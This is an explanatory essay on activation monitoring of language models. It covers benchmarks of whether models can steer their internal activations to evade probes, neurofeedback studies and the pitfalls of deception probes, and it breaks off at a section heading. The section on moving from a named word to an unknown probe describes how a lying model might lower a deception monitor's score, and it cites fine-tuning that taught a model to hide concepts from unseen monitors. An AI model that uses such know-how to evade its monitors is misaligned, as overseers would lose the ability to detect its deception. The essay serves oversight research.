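Kowalski and colleagues turned this task into a benchmark and ran it on 25 open models from seven families. The models were released between 2024 and 2026 and had between 4 and 744 billion parameters. Each model copied 50 neutral sentences while thinking, or not thinking, about each of ten concrete concepts, such as bread.

They measured the projection of the activation onto the concept's direction, which is |h| times the cosine similarity. In the toy example, the projection is 3. Doubling h to (6, 8) leaves the similarity at 0.6 but doubles the projection to 6. A model can therefore lower its projection without changing the similarity, by shrinking the whole activation. Gemma 3 27B did this to some extent in its later layers. When it tried not to think about a concept, its activations still pointed towards the concept more than usual, but they were also shorter,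 which brought the projection closer to normal.

Most of the benchmark's measures express a change in units of ordinary variation, a quantity called d′:

d′ = (average with the instruction − average without it) / standard deviation without it

If a concept's projection averages 10 without an instruction, with a standard deviation of 2 across sentences, and averages 22 with an instruction, d′ is 6. The table gives results for three models. Dial Rank is a correlation, and a value of 1 means the projections rose in exactly the order requested. The other five measures are based on d′.

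| Measure | What the model has to do | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engage | Raise a concept | 13.96 | 1.38 | 0.83 |
| Suppress | Push it below its level without instructions | 0.43 | 1.45 | 0.15 |
| Dial Rank | Think about it at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Temporal Control | Confine it to one part of the sentence | 4.82 | 2.32 | 0.18 |
| Coverage | Raise it even on the type of word where it rises least | 3.42 | 0.16 | −0.11 |
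| Layer Targeting | Confine it to one layer | 0.027 | −0.012 | −0.002 |
| Overall score | | 0.538 | 0.249 | 0.072 |

To get the overall score, Kowalski and colleagues convert each of the six measures to a scale on which 0.5 means no control and 1 means full control. They then take the geometric mean G of the six values and calculate the score as 2G − 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, the values are about 0.93, 0.57, 1.00, 0.85, 0.92 and 0.50. Their geometric mean is 0.77, so the score is 0.54.

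The scores ranged from 0.059 to 0.538. No model could confine a concept to a chosen layer, and few could push a concept clearly below its ordinary level. A model with no control on those two measures and perfect control on the other four would score only 0.59, so the top score reflects more control than it seems to.

Larger models did not score higher. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, while GLM 5.2, with 744 billion parameters, scored 0.271. Within most families, newer models scored lower. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that reasoning training might be responsible, or that newer models might control their activations in subtler ways that the study's measures don't detect.

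The overall score can also hide how well a model suppresses concepts, which is the ability that matters most to someone using a probe. Gemma 4 31B scored only 0.249 because it was poor at raising concepts, but it was the best of the 25 models at suppressing them. Van Deventer and colleagues found a similar split in chains of thought, where models that were good at adding or restyling text tended to be slightly worse at leaving something out.

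Control was strongest in the deeper half of the network, and on punctuation and words like "the". Copying a noun correctly probably constrains its activation tightly, whereas a comma's activation is freer to vary, like the spare number in the earlier toy example. Still, most models could raise a concept on every type of word. They could also do so during harder tasks. Gemma 3 27B factored polynomials at five levels of difficulty while thinking about an unrelated concept, with accuracy falling from 96% to 11% as the problems got harder. The concept remained elevated except perhaps at the hardest level, and thinking about it did not reduce accuracy.

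In simple tasks, this kind of control sometimes reduced what activation monitors detected.

Nobody trained the models to control their activations. Kowalski and colleagues scored two Olmo models at several points in their training, and both models' scores rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in pre-training to about 0.38 at the end. After the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, the scores were about 0.42 and 0.40. Part of the rise is probably just better instruction-following, since a model that doesn't understand "think about bread" can't obey it. But that shouldn't reassure developers, who can't avoid teaching models to follow instructions.

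These scores can't be compared directly with those from CoT-Control, which tests control over the chain of thought. Olmo 3.1 32B scored 0.402 on activations, and Van Deventer and colleagues measured an average compliance of 0.029 for the reasoning version of the same model, but this doesn't mean that the model controls its activations fourteen times as well. The activation score depends on how far a projection moves relative to its usual variation. The chain-of-thought score depends on whether the text obeys a rule, so a model that has to write in capitals can fail with its first word.

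Part of the activation scale also depends on which models the researchers tested. For Engage, Coverage and Temporal Control, they set full marks 2% above the best model's result. If a new model doubled the best Engage result and they updated the scale, every other model's overall score would fall even though those models hadn't changed. A fair comparison would need the same models and similar instructions on both sides, and even then comparing rankings would be safer than comparing scores.

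### Learning from a score

In the copying task, the prompt names the concept, but to evade a probe, a model would usually have to guess or learn which direction the probe reads. Neurofeedback experiments test whether a model can learn this. In the human version, researchers show people a measurement of their own brain activity, and some people have learned to control the firing of a single neuron this way.

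*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* adapted the idea in 2025 by showing models sentences labelled according to the models' own activations, then asking for new sentences that would receive a particular label. The models succeeded. Aoki and colleagues objected in 2026 that a model could learn from the examples what sort of sentence receives the label, without access to its activations. When they made models repeat a fixed sentence instead, they found no reliable control over activations.

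In October 2026, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues tested the objection in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. They had one model write sentences and computed the score from either its own activations or another model's. After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by 24 points on a 100-point scale, and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its own by 11. But both moved other models' scores by similar amounts. The two models had apparently learned which sentences score well, as Aoki and colleagues suspected.

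The researchers then fixed the sentence, so that a model could change its score only by processing the same words differently. They used 42 different scores, most of them designed to be hard to guess from the text. They also ran control sessions with random scores, because activations drift anyway as a conversation gets longer. Their measure of control is the difference between two effects:

control = (real − random, when told to raise the score) − (real − random, when told to lower it)

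For example, if the score is 3 points higher with real feedback than with random feedback when the model tries to raise it, and 1 point higher when the model tries to lower it, the difference is 2 points. By the thirtieth turn, Qwen3.5-27B had reached a difference of 1.8 points, while Qwen3.6-27B had reached 1.1 and Gemma-4-31B only 0.4. The other seven models stayed within 0.2 points of zero.

These results don't match the benchmark's ranking. Qwen3.5-9B and Olmo 3.1 32B were among the best at controlling a named concept on the benchmark, scoring 0.456 and 0.402, but showed no control here. Qwen3.6-27B showed control here but scored only 0.136 on the benchmark. Only six models appear in both studies, so this is weak evidence that a model's ability to follow an instruction like "think about bread" is a poor guide to whether it can find and move an unfamiliar direction.

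Baldelli and colleagues then used probes to produce the scores. They trained monitors for six concepts: truthfulness, deceptiveness, negative sentiment, negative emotion, immoral actions and formal style. AUROCs on new examples ranged from 0.71 for the deceptiveness monitor to 0.97. Eight models repeated sentences that a monitor flagged, such as a deceptive answer, and received the monitor's score after each turn.

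Without a chain of thought, only Qwen3.5-27B showed control, of about one point from the sixth turn to the twentieth. This control didn't help it hide, because its score rose under both instructions, as in the invented example, and rose more when it was trying to raise the score. On average over the six monitors, no model lowered its score as instructed. A model that can only raise its score can't conceal anything, though it could in principle set off false alarms that make real ones harder to pick out.

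Telling the models what the monitor detected and suggesting a way to move the score did not help. Qwen3.5-27B showed control only without this information, and in three other models the instruction to lower the score tended to raise it. This looks like the white-bear problem again, since a model can't read "make this seem less deceptive" without processing the idea of deception.

With a chain of thought before each repetition, no model showed lasting control. Qwen3.5-27B moved its scores in the right direction by up to 5 points for a few turns, then in the wrong direction from the seventh turn. When it didn't know what the score measured, it did better on the truthfulness monitor only, but with so many combinations of model and monitor, this exception could be luck. The monitors' scores on the same sentence drifted by tens of points over a session, even with random feedback, so a long conversation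 currently disturbs these probes far more than any deliberate effort by a model.

### What a model can report

If models can control only some of their activations, those may be the ones they can put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic study published in July.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds the words that an activation disposes the model to write, either now or later in the text. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the activation would change the final layer's activations at that position and later ones, and average the result over a thousand prompts. This gives a table of numbers, J. The lens multiplies an activation h by J and then applies the model's own last step, where W is the table of weights that normally turns the final activation into a score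 for each token:

lens(h) = softmax(W × rescaled Jh)

The lens outputs a ranked list of words, each with its own direction in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of an activation that a few of these directions can account for. The J-space never explains more than about 10% of the variation in the activations, but it largely determines what the model can report. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in the lens output just before the answer. When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby".

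They then split each concept's direction into its J-space part and the remainder, and repeated the swap with each part separately. Swapping the J-space parts put the new answer among the model's five most likely words in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainders, which hold about 93% of the direction's variance, did so in only 5%.

Models can also activate these reportable contents when asked. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about an old painting, "orange" ranked first at several layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" deeper in the network. Larger Claude models tended to do this more often, but size made no clear difference among the open models in the benchmark.

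The model was much less successful at suppressing a concept. When told to ignore a concept, it showed the concept less often than when told to think about it, but more often than when given no instruction. Telling it "don't think about" the concept worked even worse. In a test with 40 concepts, the forbidden concept reached the lens's top five in nearly every trial. The word "damn" did too in 82% of trials, but it never appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model registers its own failure. Whatever the explanation, an attempt to suppress a concept can leave a trace that someone could look for.

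What a model can report overlaps with what it can control, but being able to report something doesn't enable the model to suppress it. Models also use information that isn't in the J-space. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to track how many characters it has written, yet no numbers appeared in the lens while Sonnet 4.5 did this. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the model's answer but not where it broke its lines.

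Gurnee and colleagues also report that, outside the J-space, instructions to hold something in mind don't alter how the model represents a text. If this holds generally, a probe that reads information the model uses automatically would be harder to evade than one that reads a concept the model is deliberating about. The neurofeedback results leave some doubt, because many of the 42 scores used directions chosen for being hard to express in words, and three models moved the average a little. But an average of 1.8 points could come from just a few of the scores, including those for ordinary concepts such as sentiment.

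### From a named word to an unknown probe

Suppose a model tells its developers that an unsafe program is safe while a deception probe reads the model's activations. To get past the probe deliberately, the model would have to suspect that the probe exists, work out what it reads, and lower the probe's score while keeping track of the bug the model is hiding.

In the copying experiments, the prompt supplies the motive and names the concept, so the model doesn't have to work out either. It also doesn't need to think about bread to copy a sentence about a crowded bus. When its bread projection falls to the usual level, the model may not be thinking about bread, in which case a monitor that detects nothing is correct. The polynomial task was harder, but the model added an irrelevant concept to its activations and didn't have to conceal one it was using.

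The neurofeedback experiments are closer to the real problem because the flagged property is in the sentence itself. Returning a concept to its usual level does not help if that level already sets off the monitor, and few models in the benchmark could go much lower. The models in the neurofeedback experiments failed to lower the monitor's score even though they saw it after every turn, which a deployed model normally would not. This fits Berger's suggestion that models may not control what they represent as true or false. However, the researchers chose the deceptive sentences, and a model that had decided to lie might behave differently.

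These failures may not last. The models in the neurofeedback study had at most 32 billion parameters, and Kowalski and colleagues describe their own scores as minimum estimates because they didn't search for better prompts. Simple prompt changes made chains of thought several times more controllable. Training could also teach models to control their activations. Baldelli and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which McGuinness and colleagues fine-tuned a model to hide harmless concepts from monitors, and it learned to evade monitors it had never encountered. Kowalski and colleagues recommend measuring activation control in every new generation of models. They also advise developers never to train on the benchmark, because a model might learn to hide the ability instead of losing it.

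## What the reader's choice of probe adds

In the neurofeedback experiments, models failed to lower a monitor's score when instructed to. But people had built those monitors, and some critics think this is the greatest weakness of activations as evidence. To interpret several thousand numbers, a person has to choose a concept to look for, labelled examples of it, a layer, a type of classifier and a threshold. Someone who dislikes the result can change any of these and try again. On this view, both kinds of evidence are shaped to suit readers, written explanations by training and probe results by the readers themselves.

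### From a concept to a threshold

A team that wants to detect deception first has to decide what counts as deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adapt a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. They want to detect the last kind, which they call strategic deception. One of their examples is a model that summarises loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities but penalised any mention of nationality, and it learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language. The model may be planning to fool the monitor, or it may have acquired a reflex. If a probe for strategic deception does not flag this model, researchers can't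 tell whether the probe has missed a case until they know which explanation is correct.

The labelled examples determine what else varies along with the concept. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on honest answers and lies about one kind of fact, such as capital cities, and tested it on science and history, with an AUROC of 1.000 in every combination. But the lies shared a template, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned the template instead of anything about deception. Removing ambiguous examples can also make a probe look better. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) dropped every response that a labelling model had rated ambiguous. This is a common step, but a probe in real use would have to score such responses too.

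The reader also chooses which token and layer to probe. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used only the last token of each response because averaging over tokens gave worse results. That is a sensible way to build a detector, but it means they chose what to measure partly by the scores it produced.

The choice of layer can reverse a conclusion. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes to separate honest answers from instructed lies in Google's Gemma 3 models, then had the models answer in eight styles, such as a pirate's or a child's. In the largest model, a probe at layer 27 averaged an AUROC of 0.485 across the styles, no better than guessing. In a later experiment, a probe at layer 34, also trained only on plain answers, averaged about 0.92. Kumar attributes the difference to the layer. However, the average for a model with 4 billion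 parameters also differs between the two experiments, though by much less (0.76 against 0.91), and the paper doesn't explain why.

A classifier can be too simple to detect a signal. When Kumar's probes could use only the main direction of variation in the activations, their AUROCs were between 0.61 and 0.80. With the ten main directions, they were all above 0.97. A classifier can also be so flexible that it finds a pattern the network never represented, the problem that control tasks address.

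Finally, the reader decides what score should raise an alarm, and earlier choices affect how many false alarms that threshold produces. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) ask a model a question after each step of a task and read the activations at its answer. Of the three questions they tried, the more general ones caused false positives in one set of long tasks, so there they used "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" That question closely describes the misbehaviour they had planted, whereas somebody monitoring a real system would not know which question to ask.

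### The best of 400 probes

The reader can also create a finding by trying many probes and reporting the best. Suppose the activations contain no information at all about deception, and someone tests a probe on 50 deceptive and 50 honest responses. The AUROC will average 0.5, but it will vary by luck. For m positive and n negative cases, its standard deviation is:

√[(m + n + 1) / (12mn)] = √(101 / 30,000) ≈ 0.058

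A probe chosen in advance would reach 0.67 only about once in 600 attempts. Now suppose the reader tries every layer of an 80-layer network with five training datasets, which makes 400 probes. If their scores were independent, the highest would lie about 2.97 standard deviations above the average:

0.5 + 2.97 × 0.058 ≈ 0.67

The reader would therefore expect to find a probe with an AUROC of 0.67 in pure noise.

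Real probes are not independent, because neighbouring layers contain much the same numbers. When one probe scores well by chance, probes on nearby layers tend to as well. If the 400 probes behaved like 40 independent ones, the best would be expected to reach about 0.63 by chance. The reader can catch this error by testing the best probe on 100 new responses, where its score would fall back to about 0.5. The reader can also require a higher score. Keeping the chance of any false finding below 5% would mean requiring an AUROC of about 0.71 from each of the 400 probes, a score that noise reaches once in 8,000 tries.

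*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had not corrected for the number of regions they tested. The paper reproduces the mistake with BERT, a language model, using random weights. Many combinations of layer and direction appeared to track whether a film review was positive. Correcting for the number of combinations tested should remove these findings.

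A probe on the same random network also classified reviews better than chance, possibly because even an untrained network passes on some information about the words it receives. The probe can learn from this information which words go with positive reviews, although the network itself has learned nothing.

Luck of this kind matters most for weak results. It can't explain the AUROCs above 0.96 that some deception probes achieve, since 0.96 is almost eight standard deviations above chance even with only 100 responses. Those probes clearly detect something, but what they detect is disputed.

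### Did the network represent it, or did the probe learn it?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for flexible classifiers. They wanted to know whether the activations of ELMo, an early language model, represented parts of speech. A probe that predicts parts of speech accurately might be reading them from the activations, or it might be recognising each word and memorising its usual part of speech.

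To separate these, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45. If "dog" drew tag 12, it kept tag 12 in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could get them right only by memorising them. They subtracted a probe's accuracy on the random tags from its accuracy on the real ones and called the difference the probe's selectivity.

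A linear probe predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones, and the gap between them, its selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer predicted 97.3% of the real tags but also 92.8% of the random ones. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its accuracy on the real tags was much weaker evidence about ELMo. Which ELMo layer looked better also depended on the measure, since the first layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but lower selectivity, 26.0 against 31.4.

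Later work found faults in the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is an unnaturally easy memory exercise, because a word's control tag never changes, while real words such as "love" can change their part of speech. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped when the probes read a model with random weights. The control score must therefore depend partly on the activations, so selectivity can't measure only the probe's contribution.

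Researchers still use the idea in more careful forms. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a chain of thought lead to success on a task. Success rates differ by position in the text, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. As a control, the paper shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but otherwise randomizes the labels. All 50 probes in its main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

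This control works because the researchers already suspected that position was a confound. It can't reveal a confound that nobody has thought of, or one that always accompanies the label. If every lie in a dataset follows a template and no honest answer does, shuffling all the labels breaks their link to both the template and lying, so a probe that detects only the template would easily beat its control.

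### Looking for truth without labels

Labels are one of the reader's largest contributions, and Burns and colleagues tried to do without them by searching for a direction that treats a statement and its negation consistently. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that this requirement doesn't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, and let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A probe can output h for the "Yes" version of the question and 1 − h for the "No" version. Its loss is:

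[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0

This is the lowest possible loss, and the probe's final answer to every question is h. A probe that detects whether a question has an even number of words therefore satisfies the requirement as well as a perfect probe for truth. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could compute h. In practice, the result depends on which properties stand out in the activations.

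The experiments show how easily an unsupervised probe can find the wrong property. The researchers gave a model film reviews and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The unsupervised probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, the chance level. Many had learned to detect the added word instead, some of them perfectly. The consistency method did so in some runs but not in others, although the runs differed only in the probe's random starting weights.

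In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her opinion of each review, again chosen at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion. This is a particular problem for anyone looking for a model's beliefs, because a language model represents what many people think, and those representations can satisfy the same consistency requirement as the model's own beliefs.

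Removing the labels only moved the reader's influence to other choices. Someone still has to choose the questions, word the prompts, and decide which end of the resulting scale means "true". Picking the end that gives the higher accuracy also inflates the result. If the reader answered 100 yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin, and could swap every "yes" and "no" after seeing the score, the average accuracy would be 54% rather than 50%.

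### Probes on unfamiliar deception

A reader usually wants to detect deception that differs from the training examples, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether probes can do this is mixed. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on role-playing scenarios. Its AUROCs were 0.874 and 0.706 on two tests about insider trading, and only 0.606 on a test where the model deliberately performs badly. Probes trained directly on each test scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations did contain the relevant information, but the role-play probe had found a direction that often did not work well outside role-play.

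Yoo and Skapars then split the activations into 100 main directions and searched for a few on which the role-play probe would do better. With a good selection, the probe reached 0.929 on the harder insider-trading test and 0.832 on deliberate underperformance. But the search used labelled examples of the deception the probe was meant to generalise to, so they treat these figures as an upper bound. When a language model picked the directions from written descriptions, without those labels, the probe reached 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on underperformance.

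Kumar found worse failures. A probe trained on instructed lies was close to perfect on similar data, but its AUROC was 0.147 on another deception dataset in the largest model. Chance is 0.5, so the probe usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. Someone who reversed the probe's scale after seeing this result could report 0.853.

More varied training data helped the probe handle changes of style. After Kumar added examples in four styles, the probe averaged 0.983 on the other four. He compares this with the earlier average of 0.485, but much of that gap comes from the change of layer. At the same layer, the probe improved from 0.921 to 0.983.

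In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested lie detection on four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. For familiar kinds of lie, seeing the activations nearest the output helped the auditor a great deal, while deeper access added little. For kinds of lie absent from the training data, seeing more of the network did not always help. Their figures may be somewhat too high, because they kept the best test score among several probe designs at each level of access. They also cite earlier work in which detectors failed on certain lies, especially those that the transcript alone did not reveal, which are the lies people most want to detect by reading activations.

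Some probes transfer well between models. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid choosing a layer by joining the activations from every layer into one list. They describe each case by the angles between its list and those of a few hundred reference examples, and a probe trained on one model's angles can then be used on another's. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their AUROC above chance, so a score of 0.90 would become 0.84 or better. These probes predicted properties such as correct answers and unsafe replies, not deception. On the TruthfulQA trivia questions, the average AUROC fell from 0.891 to 0.725, although probes trained on each model could still detect the property.

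### Whether anyone knows the right labels

Testing a probe requires cases where the tester already knows whether the model is being deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have enough of these for strategic deception. Many datasets get a model to lie by giving it a role. In one case from the MASK dataset, the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and unwavering eyes, as if it were writing fiction. The dataset's rules would count the answer as dishonest, but an author who writes a lying character isn't deceiving anyone, so a perfect deception probe might not flag it.

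A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen under questioning. Telling it only to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. The researchers therefore think the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, which would make its claim to be Qwen an honest mistake. A dataset that labelled the claim as a lie would penalise an accurate probe.

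In Kumar's main dataset, a probe scored almost perfectly even though many of the labels were doubtful. In 29 to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had been told to lie but gave the correct answer anyway. The probe separated these from honest examples just as well as it separated successful lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both. It may have detected an intention to deceive, or simply the instruction in the prompt, but it did not detect whether the answer was a lie.

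Research on lying in people has a similar weakness. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) found that only 12.46% of the reports it reviewed used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. Another 38.06% used labels that were clear but unverifiable, typically because the researchers had told some participants to lie. The review estimates that unverifiable labels may raise reported accuracy by 5.7 percentage points.

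Hollinsworth and colleagues make the target narrower to avoid some of these problems. They look for knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that the model believes are false, and leave aside whether it intends to mislead. They accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the output of a software tool.
- The model says it when the researchers remove a pressure that would make it say the opposite.
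- The model could do well on its training data only by learning it.

They trained their probes mainly on the first kind, where the transcript alone determines the label. The training set has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and they estimate that under 1% of the labels are wrong. They then tested two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one model had the goal, so the same words were a lie only when that model produced them. The probe distinguished the two models with an AUROC of 0.995.

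This is much better evidence for activations than a high score on lies that a careful reader could spot. It also resolves some of the doubts about transfer, since the probe had learned mostly from lies that contradicted the conversation. But the comparison is between two models, so any difference between the networks could have changed the scores, even one unrelated to lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested whether probes could tell a model's true hidden goal from other goals, and report AUROCs of up to 0.997.

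The labels still depend on the third kind of evidence. Smith and colleagues warned in 2025 that training a fact into a model doesn't guarantee that the model believes it, and that researchers would have to check for that belief in the same ways as for any other. The high score is some evidence that the training worked, since a probe would have had little to detect if neither model believed it had the goal. But a failed test would have been hard to interpret, because either the probe or the labels could have been wrong.

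### Checks on the reader

Defenders of activations can accept most of these criticisms and reply that the model didn't cause the errors. Training that rewards convincing text can produce text that passes whatever checks the graders use, but checking a badly chosen layer doesn't make it more misleading. If the reader's errors are ordinary mistakes, standard scientific methods should reduce them.

The most useful check is to test a probe on examples from a source that wasn't used to build it. Holding back a random tenth of one dataset isn't enough, because those examples share the template, style and labelling rule of the rest. The reader also has to fix the layer, the direction of the scale and the threshold before looking at the new results. Otherwise the new source becomes part of the search for a probe, as it did when Yoo and Skapars used theirs to choose directions.

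Random-label controls give a fair baseline only if the reader repeats every step with the random labels, including the choice of the best layer. Repeating the analysis on a network with random weights instead shows how much of the score comes from the input text rather than from anything the network learned.

Several probes can also check one another if their mistakes differ. If two probes each flag 5% of innocent cases and their errors are independent, both will flag only 0.25% of them. If both learned the same template, the figure could remain close to 5%. Boxo and colleagues trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations and trained another, repeating this until they could find no more. They found about 20 directions in one model and nearly 100 in others. So it is easy to build many probes that use different directions, but these were all trained on the same labelled arguments,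 and an error in the labels would affect every one. Probes built by different teams from different examples would be a better check.

Interventions test whether the model uses what a probe reads. The researcher changes the activation along the probe's direction and observes whether the behaviour changes as expected. In the earlier toy example, changing the spare number would leave the output at 2, which would show that the later layers don't use the number the probe reads. The researcher also has to make equally large changes in random directions for comparison, since a big enough disturbance will alter almost any behaviour. Anthropic's researchers included this control when they weakened their model's representation of being in a test.

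Interventions can produce both false negatives and false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes networks in which disabling one pathway causes another to take over, so the behaviour doesn't change even though the network had been using the information. Researchers can also activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use and wrongly credit it with the behaviour. An intervention that has the predicted effect is still better evidence than a high AUROC alone, and Yoo and Skapars list the lack of an intervention among the limits of their study.

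Together, these checks work well against probes that succeed by luck, and reasonably well against probes that detect templates or styles. They work less well against problems with the labels. If every dataset of lies consists of models following instructions to lie, a probe that detects the instructions rather than the lying will pass on every held-out source, and separate teams will agree about it.

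### When the reading decides which model survives

The reply depends on the assumption that nobody selects activations for the impression they make on a reader. That was false of the developer who discarded every flagged model until one passed, and it is also false when a developer ranks finished models by their scores.

Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a model, runs an honesty probe on each and releases the one that looks most honest. Each version's score is the sum of two parts:

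score = actual honesty + the probe's error on that version

Suppose both parts vary independently between versions, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of the 20 scores will then average about 2.64, of which 1.32 is real honesty and 1.32 is error in the model's favour. The company has picked a better model than it would have by chance, but the probe makes that model look twice as honest as it is. With 1,000 versions, the expected error grows to about 2.3.

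The result is worse if the versions hardly differ in honesty. If their honesty has a standard deviation of only 0.2, about 96% of the winning score will be error, and the company will have chosen the version whose honesty the probe overestimates the most.

Here the error comes from the released model, so the same probe will misread it in the same direction on new data, and a careful repeat of the test will seem to confirm the first result. When the best of 400 probes was chosen, fresh data exposed the mistake because the winning probe had scored well by chance on a particular set of responses.

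This can happen without any version intending it. Smith and colleagues' stick insect does not decide to look like a twig, and an image generator trained to fool another network does not decide to fool it on any given occasion. Similarly, the released model's activations can mislead the company even if the model has no control over them and no reward ever depended on them, because they have still been selected for making a good impression on a reader. Activations were supposed to differ from written explanations in not having been selected this way.

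A second probe that wasn't used to make the choice can reveal the problem, but only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first probe's. If the two probes' errors have a correlation of 0.8 and the same spread, the second will overstate the honesty of the best of the 20 versions by about 1.06, compared with 1.32 for the first. Two probes trained on the same instructed lies could easily have errors this correlated.

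A company can make the same kind of selection without deciding to. Its researchers may drop a training method because the resulting models score badly on a probe, or adjust a setting until the score improves. An outsider who receives only the final model and its good score can't tell how much of that score came from such choices. To judge that, the outsider would need to know how many versions the company examined and which probes it used to choose between them.

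## Turning activations back into text

Researchers can train a model to describe an activation in text by rewarding it when the text matches the activation, regardless of what a human reader thinks of the text. Similarly, a company can select activations to suit a reader.

Each position implies something different about text generated from activations. If written explanations mislead mainly because graders reward them for being convincing, this text should be more trustworthy. Bengio's group would expect this, since it holds that the objective matters more than the medium. If any learned output can stop meaning what it seems to mean, this text will have faults of its own. And if the main problem is that readers decide what to look for, a tool that describes an activation without being asked about anything in particular should help.

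### A description that has to rebuild the activation

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced Anthropic's version of this tool in May. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it into some other form. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), that form is English. It has two parts, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study. Training repeats these steps:

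1. The researchers run text through the model under study, record an activation h at one layer, and rescale it to a length of 1.
2. They give the verbalizer a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, and insert h where the numbers for one token would normally go. The verbalizer writes a description z, usually four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h, reads z and outputs a list of numbers, AR(z).
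4. The optimiser changes both parts to bring AR(z) closer to h.

The quantity to reduce is the average squared distance between the two:

loss = E[|h − AR(z)|²]

For a toy activation h = (0.6, 0.8) and a reconstruction of (0.8, 0.6), the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. To judge whether that is good, the researchers compare it with the error from guessing the average activation every time:

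fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss / E[|h − average h|²]

If guessing the average gave an error of 0.4, the toy reconstruction would explain 1 − 0.08/0.4, or 80%, of the variance. The NLAs for three Claude models explained 60 to 80% of it.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if it leads to a smaller reconstruction error. The loss does not require the description to be readable, or even to be about the activation. Gibberish would work just as well if the reconstructor could decode it, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved.

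Two additions keep the text readable. Before the main training, Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of many snippets of text. The verbalizer learns to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This alone explains 30 to 40% of the variance. The main training then includes a penalty, called the KL divergence, for moving away from this starting style:

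KL = Σ p(token) log[p(token)/q(token)]

Here p is the probability that the verbalizer now gives a token, and q is the probability it gave after learning from the summaries. The penalty is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. If training raises one token from 1% to 50% and shrinks all the others in proportion, the penalty is about 1.6.

Readers have some influence on the text. The reward doesn't depend on them, but the style comes from Claude, which developers trained partly on people's approval. Claude also wrote the summaries under instructions to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about", and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

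The reconstructor also reads the descriptions, and training selects them for their effect on it. A grader who rewards convincing text can reward a false belief, but the reconstructor's output counts only if it matches the recorded activation, so misleading the reconstructor never raises the reward. The text could still mislead people if the two parts came to use a phrase in a sense that no person would guess.

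### Test awareness that Claude Opus 4.6 did not write down

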